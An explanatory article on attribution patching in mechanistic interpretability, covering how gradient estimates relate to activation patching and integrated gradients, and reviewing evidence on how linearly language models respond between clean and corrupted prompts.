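# How linear transformers are between clean and corrupted inputs, and what this means for finding circuits with gradients

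## What do gradient methods estimate when they look for a circuit?

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much each internal part of a language model contributes to a behaviour. It is a method from mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into algorithms that people can follow. The direct way to measure a part's contribution is to replace its value with the value it takes on a slightly different input and rerun the rest of the model. This takes one run per part, and large models have billions of parts. Attribution patching estimates all the contributions from a single gradient calculation. The estimates are exact if the output changes in proportion to the change in the replaced value, but how closely real models meet this condition has to be measured.

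### Heads, neurons and circuits

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each token position then has its own running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the results of all earlier layers.

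Two kinds of layer write to the stream. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the stream's components. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

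Researchers often draw a transformer as a graph, with heads and neurons as nodes and an edge wherever a later component takes an earlier one's output as input. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. The circuit has 26 heads. Roughly, some heads detect that one name occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to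 the output.

The task is still used, even though GPT-2 small is a tiny, old model, because there is a published circuit to compare against. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives this as one reason for choosing the task.

### Swapping values between two runs

The sentence above is the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", and its correct answer is "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so it is positive when the model gives "Mary" the higher logit.

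The close match between the prompts helps isolate the components that track the giver. A sentence like this also activates many components unrelated to who gave what to whom, such as those that register English text, make a name likely as the next word, or favour names already mentioned. Most of these behave alike on both prompts, so swapping their values between the runs has little effect. The method therefore finds only what differs between the prompts. The two prompts are identical up to the second clause, and GPT-2's attention heads look only backwards, so every internal value before the giver's name is identical too, and swapping those values has no effect.

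Any list of important components is also specific to the contrast between the clean and corrupted inputs. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) detected only one of the three name mover heads when they changed the giver's name, as in the example. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead, almost every variant of activation patching detected all three.

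Activation patching, the method for making this swap, takes three runs. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and stores its internal values (the source run), runs it on the other prompt to get a baseline for the metric (the base run), then repeats the base run with one component's value overwritten by the stored one. The model recomputes everything after that component as usual. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* applies this to the IOI pair, inserting the clean residual stream into the corrupted run at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, patching has an effect only at the position of the giver's name. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect shifts to the final position, where the model must produce its answer. These results show where the information about the giver is at each depth, but not what computation the model performs on it.

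Either prompt can be the base. Inserting clean values into the corrupted run is called denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Inserting corrupted values into the clean run is called noising, and it tests whether the behaviour needs that component. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to explain why the two tests are not symmetric. Suppose the output requires both A and B. Denoising A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted, whereas noising either one breaks the behaviour. If A or B alone is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising only one does nothing. The choice of base matters less than usual for the John and Mary pair because the same circuit handles both prompts. It matters more when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names and no indirect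 object to identify.

In the notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, let a be the component's value in the base run and a + δ its value in the source run. The patching effect is then

M(a + δ) − M(a)

where M is the metric as a function of this one value, with the rest of the base run's context fixed. For a denoising patch on the IOI pair, a is the value on the prompt where Mary gives the bag, and a positive effect means that the clean value pushes the answer back towards "Mary". Noising exchanges the two endpoints. It also changes the function M, because the surrounding context now comes from the other prompt, and this is why the noising effect is generally not just the denoising effect with its sign flipped.

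Each patching effect needs its own forward pass (one run from input to output). This is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons to patch on a single 1,024-token prompt, with each neuron counted separately at each token position. Averaging over many prompt pairs multiplies the number of forward passes by the number of pairs.

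### Replacing the swap with a slope

Nanda's proposal was to treat the patch as a small local change and to approximate the model near the base run by a linear function. The gradient of the metric with respect to a component's value, ∇M(a), gives the rate at which the metric would change if that value moved slightly. Attribution patching multiplies this rate by the full distance of the swap:

∇M(a) · δ

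Suppose a neuron has the value 0.2 in the base run and 0.6 in the source run, and the gradient of the logit difference at that neuron is 5. The value changes by 0.4, so the predicted rise in the logit difference is 0.4 × 5 = 2. A head's output in GPT-2 small is a vector of 768 numbers at each position, so the dot product multiplies the change in each entry by that entry's gradient and adds up the results.

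Attribution patching saves computation by using backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards from the output, computing the derivative of the metric with respect to every intermediate value along the way. Training uses these derivatives only to compute the derivatives for the weights, but attribution patching uses them directly. One forward pass on the source prompt gives the source values, another on the base prompt gives the base values, and one backward pass from the metric gives all the gradients. Each component then requires only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

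Nanda calculates the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,200 heads. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, making it roughly 30,000 times faster. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch whole layers or whole heads first and split up only the ones that matter. The speedup is still large enough to have changed practice, and Zhang and Wang describe attribution patching as a standard tool in automated circuit discovery and large-scale circuit tracing.

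The scores also add up, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. This follows from the linear formula and would hold however nonlinear the model was, so it is not evidence that the true effects add up in the same way.

### From components to connections

A list of important heads does not show which head feeds which. For that, researchers patch edges: they change what one later component receives from one earlier component and leave every other reader of the residual stream undisturbed. The number of edges grows with the square of the number of components, so exhaustive patching becomes hopeless sooner. Nanda sketched a gradient version. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned it into an algorithm, edge attribution patching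 or EAP. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

(u's output in the source run − u's output in the base run) · (gradient of M with respect to v's input in the base run)

One backward pass is still enough because the residual stream is additive. The input to v is the sum of everything written earlier, and the derivative with respect to any term of a sum equals the derivative with respect to the sum. All the edges that arrive at v therefore share one gradient and differ only in how much each sender's output changes between the prompts. An attention head reads the stream separately through its queries, keys and values, so it has three inputs and three sets of incoming edges. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies. Separating these edges makes it possible to see that, in the IOI circuit, the heads that suppress the repeated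 name act on the name movers' queries and so affect where the name movers attend.

Syed and colleagues average the absolute scores over a set of prompt pairs, rank the edges and keep the top k as the circuit. Later variants replace the single gradient with an average of gradients from several points between the two inputs, as in integrated gradients. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) presents this as a step towards more faithful circuits.

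The term "attribution patching" covers estimates of two different patching effects. Nanda's formula uses the gradient on the corrupted run to estimate the effect of patching in clean activations, while Syed and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues use the gradient on the clean run to estimate the effect of patching in corrupted ones.

### The choice of metric

The metric determines which effect the researcher is trying to estimate with a gradient method, and it adds its own curvature to any curvature in the network.

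The logit difference adds very little nonlinearity. Apart from the final rescaling, logits are a linear function of the last residual stream, so a head that adds a fixed vector favouring "Mary" raises the difference by about the same amount whatever the other heads do. If a component raises all names equally, its effect cancels out. Probability depends exponentially on the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Log probability is roughly linear in the answer's logit while the answer is unlikely, but flattens out as the answer's probability approaches 1.

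In GPT-2 small, head 11.10 makes the correct name in IOI less likely. Zhang and Nanda found this head when they patched with the logit difference as the metric, but missed it when they used probability. The original answer's probability on the corrupted prompts already averaged only 0.03, so a harmful head could barely lower it further.

Logit difference can make a damaging patch look like a substantial recovery. On a symmetric pair like John and Mary, a patch that breaks the model and leaves both names equally likely moves the metric from its negative corrupted value to zero, halfway to the clean value. Checking the two logits separately exposes this. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched output distribution lies from the original one, is a worse choice for gradients. Syed and colleagues note that it equals zero in the unpatched run and can never be negative.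 The unpatched run is therefore at a minimum, where the gradient is zero, so every component scores zero.

### What the estimate takes for granted

All these formulas assume that the metric is linear along the patch segment, the straight line from a to a + δ, while the rest of the base run's context stays fixed. Activation patching measures the difference in the metric between the two ends of the segment. Attribution patching estimates that difference by extending the slope at a in a straight line to a + δ. The two agree exactly if the metric is linear along the segment. If it curves, the estimate can be too large, too small or of the wrong sign. Nanda was optimistic because one head's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, so swapping it should not move the model far from where the slope was taken.

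False negatives do more harm than false positives. Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, and Kramár and colleagues use it as a filter. They rank all components by the size of the estimate, then work down the list with real activation patching. If a component has a high estimate but no real effect, this check removes it after one wasted forward pass. A false negative has a large real effect but a low estimate, which places it among the millions or billions of components that nobody will ever patch. The finished circuit then lacks that component, and nothing in the results shows the gap.

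Plain EAP has no such check, so false positives also do harm there, by taking places among the top k edges. Syed and colleagues recommend following it with ACDC, an older algorithm that tests edges by actual patching. But ACDC then tests only the edges that EAP kept, so it can prune those that don't matter but can't restore an edge that EAP dropped because its gradient happened to be near zero in the base run.

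## Why do gradients, integrated gradients and patching agree when the model is linear?

Suppose the metric is a linear function of one component's value, M(a) = w · a + c, where w is a fixed vector of slopes and c is a constant. Patching replaces the base value a with the source value a + δ, which changes the metric by w · δ. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient at a by δ, and since the gradient is w everywhere, it also gives w · δ. Integrated gradients uses an average of gradients between the two values instead, but each of them is w wherever it is taken, so the result is the same.

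To find a component's effect in a linear model, we multiply its gradient by how much its value changes between the two prompts. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The second investment has a much steeper slope, but $100,000 in the first becomes $105,000, while $1,000 in the second becomes only $10,000. An investor can use the slopes to decide where to put the next dollar, but has to multiply each slope by the amount invested to find what each investment contributed. In the same way, a component with a steep gradient has no patching effect if its value is the same on both prompts.

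### Integrated gradients

In a nonlinear model the slope depends on where one measures it. Integrated gradients, or IG, averages the slope over a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method to divide a network's output among its input features, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a question. It compares the input x with a baseline x′, for which they used a black image or an all-zero word embedding. The score of feature i is

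(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope for feature i while all the features move together along a straight line. In patching, the values from the matched prompt take the place of the black image.

Sundararajan and colleagues motivate averaging the gradient along the path with a network of one unit, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes by 1, but the gradient at the input is zero, so multiplying it by the distance gives a score of zero. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct change of 1.

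The method's scores for all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′) for every differentiable function, and also for functions with a few kinks, like this one. Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line, the rate at which F changes is the sum over features of F's slope with respect to each feature times the rate at which that feature changes. Integrating this sum from start to finish gives the total change in F.

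A computer replaces the integral with a sum over equally spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation system. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the correct total and adding points if they don't. This checks the numerical integration, but not whether the method has divided the total sensibly, because many different divisions have the same sum.

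### Moving one component alone

If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, there is nothing to divide, and completeness gives that feature the whole change in the output. Activation patching creates exactly this situation inside the model. Define

g(t) = M(a + tδ)

so that g(0) is the metric in the base run and g(1) is the metric after the patch. By the chain rule, the slope of g at t is ∇M(a + tδ) · δ. The fundamental theorem of calculus then gives

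M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) · δ dt

The left side is the patching effect, and the right side is IG along the patch segment, summed over the entries of the component's vector. The two are equal however strongly the metric curves. If the gradient is constant on the segment, the integral reduces to ∇M(a) · δ, which is attribution patching, so one gradient is enough to compute the patching effect exactly.

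Ancona and colleagues gave the same identity for input features. Occlusion sets one feature to zero and measures the change in the output. This change equals the feature's value times the average gradient with respect to that feature as it alone moves from zero to its actual value. The only difference from ordinary IG is that the other features stay at their actual values.

In a transformer, only the components before the patched one, or in parallel with it, stay fixed. Later components respond to the patch, and the gradient includes their responses.

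IG along a single component's segment is therefore a slow way to do activation patching. Zhang and Wang count the passes needed for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. With ten points per head, IG takes 10,240 backward passes for one prompt, each with its own forward pass. Patching every head directly takes 1,024 forward passes and gives the exact answer. They include single-head IG in their comparisons as a reference that should be as accurate as any gradient method can be.

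Some of their measurements are hard to reconcile with the identity. On the IOI task in Pythia-410M, a small open model, they measured IG's average error on the five heads with the largest effects, as a share of the range of true effects. The error was 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35. On a smooth function, adding points should bring the error close to zero. So the number of points can't explain the gap between IG and patching in this experiment. The two calculations more likely differed in some detail, such as which values they held fixed.

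### The error of a single gradient

Attribution patching uses the slope at t = 0 for the whole segment. Its error is the part of the change that this slope misses, and integrating by parts gives an exact expression for it:

error = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) · δᵀH(a + tδ)δ dt

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's value. The quantity δᵀHδ measures how fast the slope changes in the direction of the patch, so curvature in other directions does not affect the error. The factor (1 − t) gives the most weight to curvature near the base value, because an early change in slope affects the rest of the segment.

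If the Hessian is the same along the whole segment, the integral is ½δᵀHδ. In general, Zhang and Wang write the error as

½δᵀHδ + Φ, with |Φ| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6

where H is now the Hessian at the base value, and L₃ limits how fast the Hessian can change along the segment. The first term grows with the square of the patch's size and the limit on the second with its cube. For a patch twice as large in the same direction, the estimate doubles, the quadratic part of the error becomes four times as large, and the limit on the cubic part eight times. This is the mathematical case for Nanda's hope that the approximation works when patches are small. The Hessian matters as much as the size, however, and a small patch in a sharply curved direction can have a larger error than a big patch in a nearly straight one.

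In the earlier example, the neuron's value goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and the gradient at the start is 5, so attribution patching predicts that the logit difference will rise by 5 × 0.4 = 2. If the slope falls steadily, with a second derivative of −5, the quadratic term is ½ × (−5) × 0.4² = −0.4 and the true rise is 1.6. The slope at the end of the segment is then 5 − 5 × 0.4 = 3, which would give a prediction of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The two predictions are off by 0.4 in opposite directions, so their average is exactly 1.6.

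The same cancellation happens in general. To leading order, the slope at the far end exceeds the slope at the start by δᵀHδ. Averaging the two slopes adds half of this difference to the original estimate, which is the quadratic term that attribution patching left out. The remaining error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/12, where L₃ bounds how fast the Hessian changes anywhere on the segment. If the metric is quadratic along the segment, L₃ is zero and the average is exact.

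The far-end gradient has to come from the base run with the component overwritten to a + δ. The component also has this value in the source run, where a single backward pass gives the gradients for all components at once. But every other component has its source value there too, so the gradient is the slope of a different function. Nanda's formal definition of attribution patching includes this condition, since it differentiates with respect to the component's value while holding the input fixed.

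In the correct context, though, the two-ended average saves no computation. To get the far-end gradient, the researcher must first run the base prompt with the source value inserted, and that run already gives the exact patching effect. The average is mainly useful for explaining what the error consists of. Methods that correct the quadratic term with little computation use the curvature at the base value instead.

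### A saturated attention score

A head computes its attention weights by applying a softmax to scores, one for each token it can attend to. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the score of the token whose key changes, relative to the combined scores of the other tokens.

Suppose the metric is the attention weight, σ(z), and a patch lowers z from 6 to −2. The weight falls from σ(6) = 0.998 to σ(−2) = 0.119, a change of −0.878. In the base run the head already gives this token nearly all its attention, so the sigmoid is almost flat there, with a slope of 0.0025. Multiplying this slope by the change in z, −8, gives a gradient estimate of −0.020. The estimate has the right sign but is about 44 times too small, so this patch would rank far below others with much weaker effects.

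Reversing the patch raises z from −2 to 6 in the same context. The true change is 0.878. The slope at −2 is 0.105, which predicts a change of 0.840, about 4% too low. Both patches cover the same segment of the same curve, so whether attribution patching finds this component depends only on which end is the base.

| Estimate of the change from 6 to −2 | Value |
|---|---|
| True change | −0.878 |
| Gradient at 6 | −0.020 |
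| Gradient at 6 plus the quadratic term | −0.098 |
| Average of the gradients at 6 and −2 | −0.430 |
| IG with five midpoints | −0.887 |

The quadratic term contributes only −0.079, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at 6 and has almost no curvature there. It bends more further along, but derivatives at the starting point contain very little information about that bend. The cubic limit on the remainder is too loose to help. The third derivative of a sigmoid reaches 1/8, so the limit is (1/8) × 8³/6, or about 10.7, while the sigmoid itself can never change by more than 1. Averaging the gradients at the two ends does better but still finds only half the change, because the sigmoid is steepest between them, at z = 0.

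To compute IG with five points, we divide the segment into five equal pieces and take the slope at the middle of each, at 5.2, 3.6, 2.0, 0.4 and −1.2. The slopes are 0.005, 0.026, 0.105, 0.240 and 0.178, with an average of 0.111. Multiplying the average by −8 gives −0.887, within about 1% of the true change. With so few points, their placement matters. Sundararajan and colleagues' formula puts each point at the end of its piece, which gives −0.943 when starting from 6, an error of 7%.

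### Two components that multiply

The sigmoid is nonlinear in a single variable. A metric can also be linear in each component separately but nonlinear when several components change together. The simplest example is f(a, b) = ab. If both components are 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, the output is also 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run.

In denoising, the corrupted run is the base. Raising a to 1 while b stays at 0 leaves the product at 0, so the patching effect is 0. The gradient with respect to a is b, which is also 0, so attribution patching is exact. The same holds for b. In the other direction, the clean run is the base, and lowering either component to 0 changes the output by −1. Each gradient is now 1 and each component changes by −1, so attribution patching is again exact.

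IG along the joint path gives each component a score of ½, which differs from both of these results. The two components rise together from 0 to 1, so they have the same value t at every point, and the gradient with respect to either one is t, which averages ½ over the path. The two scores add up to 1, the full difference between the runs, as completeness requires. The denoising effects instead add up to 0, and the noising effects to −2, twice the total change of −1.

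This is the AND gate that makes denoising and noising asymmetric, written as a formula. Each number is correct but measures something different. Denoising *a* measures the effect of restoring *a* while *b* is corrupted, and noising *a* measures the effect of corrupting *a* while *b* is intact. Joint IG splits the effect of restoring both between *a* and *b*. As an estimate of a patching effect, it is ½ too high for denoising and ½ too low for noising, and using more points along the path won't reduce the error.

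For the product, taking the far-end gradient from the source run gives a wrong estimate of the patching effect. For the denoising patch of a, the gradient with respect to a is 0 in the base run because b is 0. Overwriting a leaves b at 0, so the far-end gradient is also 0. In the source run, b is 1, so the gradient is 1. Averaging the gradients from the two runs gives ½, which is the joint IG score, but the true patching effect is 0.

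*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) generalises this example. It expands the output as a Taylor series around the baseline and separates the terms that involve one variable from the interaction terms that involve several. IG gives each variable all of the terms that involve only that variable, and divides each interaction in proportion to the powers of the variables in it. It therefore splits ab evenly, and gives two thirds of a²b to a and one third to b. Occlusion gives the whole of an interaction to every variable in it.

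Their example is a scene classifier whose output is 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. With all three objects present, the output is 5. Occlusion scores the book at 5 and the desk and lamp at 2 each, for a total of 9. IG scores the book at 3⅔ and the desk and lamp at ⅔ each, for a total of 5. Occlusion corresponds to noising with the sign reversed. Denoising starts from the baseline, where the other objects are absent, so it would score the book at 3 and the desk and lamp at 0. Apart from the sign, a component's noising and denoising effects therefore differ by the sum of all the interactions it takes part in.

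How to divide an interaction is a matter of convention. Moving a first and then b would give the whole product to b, and moving b first would give it to a. Both orders satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two variables with the same role and the same values. They also discuss an alternative that averages over all orders. For the minimum of two variables that rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, IG gives all the credit to the smaller variable, while the average over orders gives half to each. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several later proofs that single out IG and notes that each one fixes the path in advance.

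Real networks can also be closer to linear in single features than in many at once. Ancona and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In one, the plain gradient matched single-pixel occlusion better than IG did, as one would expect if the output were nearly linear in each pixel but not in all of them together. In another, they blanked out pixels in the order each method ranked them. Removing pixels in occlusion's order changed the output more at first, but after about 20 pixels, IG's order changed it more. The image was a zero, and IG, unlike occlusion, gave high scores to the empty space in its middle. They suggest that each pixel there matters little on its own, but that removing several together lowers the network's score.

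### What joint linearity adds

A metric can be nonlinear in two separate ways. It can curve as one component changes, or its slope with respect to one component can depend on the value of another. The table gives the simplest examples of each, for patches between arbitrary values of a and b.

| Metric | One gradient gives each single patching effect | IG on the joint path gives each single patching effect | Single effects add up to the joint effect |
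|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + 3b | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ab | Yes | No | No |
| σ(a) + σ(b) | No | Yes | Yes |
| σ(a + b) | No | No | No |

The metric is jointly linear only if it is linear in each component and the components do not interact. In the Hessian over all components, the diagonal blocks describe the metric's curvature in each component, and the off-diagonal blocks describe interactions between pairs. Patching one component involves only its own diagonal block. For the product ab, the diagonal entries are 0 and the off-diagonal entries are 1, so the quadratic term is 0 for each single patch. For the joint patch from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the quadratic term is 1, which is the entire effect.

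Transformers contain many such products. A head's output is a sum of attention weights times value vectors, and each attention score is the product of a query and a key. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly these interactions affect real circuits. Their strength is especially important for EAP-IG, because interpolating between the two inputs changes all the components together.

Even in a linear network, the effects of patching different components add up only if the components do not feed into one another. Suppose a head in layer 7 writes a number that a head in layer 8 copies to the output, and the number is 0 in one run and 1 in the other. Patching either head changes the output by 1, but patching both still changes it by only 1, because the layer 8 patch overwrites the value that the layer 7 patch affected. So Nanda adds attribution scores within a layer but not between a head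 in layer 7 and a head in layer 8.

### Agreement without linearity

If the metric is linear on the path, a single gradient and IG must agree, so a disagreement proves that it is not linear there. Agreement does not prove that the metric is linear. For example, f(t) = t + t² − t³ has a slope of 1 at t = 0 and increases by 1 between t = 0 and t = 1, so the gradient and IG agree exactly, even though the slope rises to 4/3 at t = 1/3 and falls to 0 at t = 1. Attribution patching in the reverse direction would use the slope at t = 1 and estimate an effect of zero.

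Comparing the gradients at both ends would reveal the error for this function, but not for every function. Suppose the attention score goes from −6 to 6. The sigmoid's slope is 0.0025 at both ends, so the forward and reverse estimates of the change in attention weight are both about 0.03. The actual change is 0.995. Kramár and colleagues list segments with both ends in a saturated region among the cases where the linear approximation is particularly poor. Detecting the error in these cases requires evaluating points inside the segment or running the patch itself.

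For the product ab, the gradient agrees with single-component IG at every point of each segment where only one component moves, because the function is linear there. This agreement doesn't show what happens when both components move. Comparing the gradient with joint IG reveals the interaction, because the gradient score is 0 and the joint IG score is ½.

Ancona and colleagues propose a stricter test called sensitivity-n, which requires the scores of any n features to add up to the change in output when those features are removed together. Occlusion passes for n = 1 by construction, and IG passes when n is the total number of features. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, IG, occlusion and two related methods all pass for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, and that the methods are then equivalent.

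Testing every subset is impossible, so they drew 100 random subsets of each size from a given input and computed the correlation between the summed scores and the measured changes. Correlation is a lenient measure, since scores that were all half the correct size would still correlate perfectly. One network, a very shallow MLP that classified film reviews as positive or negative, came close to passing at nearly every subset size. Each word contributed to its output almost independently of the words around it.

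## How linear are language models between two inputs when it is measured directly?

To measure linearity directly, a researcher moves an internal value in steps from the base run to the source run, rerunning the model at each step. The researcher then compares the actual change in the metric, g(t) − g(0), with t · g′(0), the change predicted by the base-run gradient. There is little direct evidence of this kind for differences between real prompts. The main experiments also move the whole residual stream at a token, rather than a single head or neuron along its own patch segment, and this is usually a much larger change than replacing one head's output.

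### Moving the last token's state part of the way

Garg and Beck (2026) ran this test in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, while studying how models cope with damaged prompts. They damaged science questions, common-sense questions and reading-comprehension passages by deleting words, replacing words with others such as "the" and "of", scrambling the letters inside words, or inserting irrelevant sentences such as "Fish swim." The right answer stayed the same. They tested pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B. They also trained two small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences, then corrupted some of the numbers.

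For each pair of prompts, they recorded the residual stream at the last token after a given layer. They then ran the clean prompt with only this state moved 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the way to its corrupted value, and measured the logit of the answer. They predicted the change in the logit by multiplying the clean run's gradient by the change in the state. At 100%, this prediction is the attribution patching estimate for a noising patch. They tested every layer of the small models, and every tenth layer plus the second-to-last in the pretrained ones.

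At 25%, the prediction was close to the real change. At 100%, the error stayed small when the model still answered the corrupted prompt correctly, but was larger when it didn't, by a factor that Garg and Beck give as about 4 in one passage and 6 to 8 in others. The errors in these two cases hardly differed after the first layer and differed most near the end of the model. The error also grew with the share of the prompt that was corrupted.

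The failures are more relevant to circuit discovery because a corrupted IOI prompt is meant to change the answer. The errors are small on examples where the corruption left the answer unchanged, so a gradient's accuracy there only shows that it works when there is little to explain.

Garg and Beck report the error in logits, not as a share of the true effect, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate an attribution score would be. An error of 2 logits is minor if the patch changes the logit by 20 but serious if the patch changes it by 3. The true effect was presumably larger in the failed examples too, since the right answer lost its lead.

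The error probably grows with depth because the last token's state differs more between the two runs in later layers. The corruption is at earlier tokens, and attention takes some layers to carry its effects to the last token. More downstream computation is unlikely to explain the extra error, because a later patch has fewer layers after it.

Longer displacements might also explain part of the gap in error between failed and repaired examples. Garg and Beck argue that they can't, because the gap widens from about 2 times at the 25% step to about 4 times at the full step, while a longer displacement would give the same ratio at every step. That holds only if the error follows a single power of the distance. Suppose the error at distance x is x² + x³, and a failed example moves a distance of 2 while a repaired one moves a distance of 1. The ratio of their errors is then 4.8 at the 25% step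 and 6 at the full step, even though both follow the same curve. A supplementary table gives better evidence that displacement isn't the whole explanation. It relates the error to a "residual norm", apparently the length of the displacement, and the slope is 3.4 to 8.9 times steeper for failed examples in the four models listed. If the residual norm is that length, there is also more curvature for failed examples over the same distance.

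Training can change how linear the response is. Garg and Beck fine-tuned their 10-layer model on sequences in which half the numbers had been replaced with zeros. After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy fell to 50% at a corruption rate of 90% instead of 40%, and the error per unit of displacement was lower.

### Near the output of GPT-2

In *Transformer Field Theory*, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) tested a contrast that does change the answer. They used 20 pairs of prompts such as "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is", with the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Madrid" as the metric. In GPT-2 small, they took the difference between the two prompts' residual streams at the last token after layer 10, and added multiples of it to the Spain run. The Spain run's gradient predicted the results well for most pairs. The absolute error grew with the step size, but the median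 error relative to the size of the effect stayed small over the range they tested.

GPT-2 small numbers its layers from 0 to 11, so only one layer and the final rescaling come after this patch, which leaves very little computation for the gradient to approximate. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez also made the full swap at other layers. Its effect was weak in early layers and rose sharply near the end of both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. This matches the IOI task, where information about the giver also reaches the last position late. Patching the last token this late therefore has large effects, and the gradient predicts them well, but both are true mostly because the model's computation is nearly complete.

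They also tested a longer prompt that lists several capitals, adding varying amounts of two chosen directions to the last token's state after layer 7. Over the range shown, the response mostly stayed within 20% of a straight line, and adding both directions together gave roughly the sum of their separate effects. Neither pattern held for larger steps. In a wider sample of layers and tokens, some sites responded almost linearly and others were strongly nonlinear. The test shows that a linear range exists at layer 7, but not that a real patch would stay inside it, because the added directions were not necessarily differences between two prompts.

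### Why a straight line in accuracy is weaker evidence

In some experiments, accuracy changes linearly between the two inputs. Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, studied three vision-language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They asked the models questions about photographs degraded with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. When they moved the state of every image token from its corrupted value towards its clean value, accuracy recovered in proportion to the distance moved.

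This doesn't imply that any model output was linear. Each answer is either right or wrong, so each question contributes a jump. If a tenth of the affected questions flip to the right answer in each tenth of the path, accuracy rises in a straight line, even if every logit difference stays flat, jumps and stays flat again. Piórczyński and colleagues asked whether a perfect correction at one layer could repair the answers, and accuracy is the right measure for that. They did not compare the results with a gradient.

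### Plateaus and stable regions

A patch in the first layers passes through almost the whole model. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word. They moved the last token's state after the first layer in small steps from its value on one prompt to its value on the other, and measured how far the final layer's output had moved from its starting point.

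In Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, how linearly the output changed between two prompts depended on the pair. For "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very", the output changed sharply around the middle and barely changed before or after. The logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve.

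This is the same problem as the attention score that goes from −6 to 6: attribution patching would underestimate the effect in either direction.

Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. They repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token extracts from English books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters. The jump became sharper as models grew and as training went on, while models with random weights gave almost straight lines. This shows that models learn the stable regions rather than getting them automatically from the architecture. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

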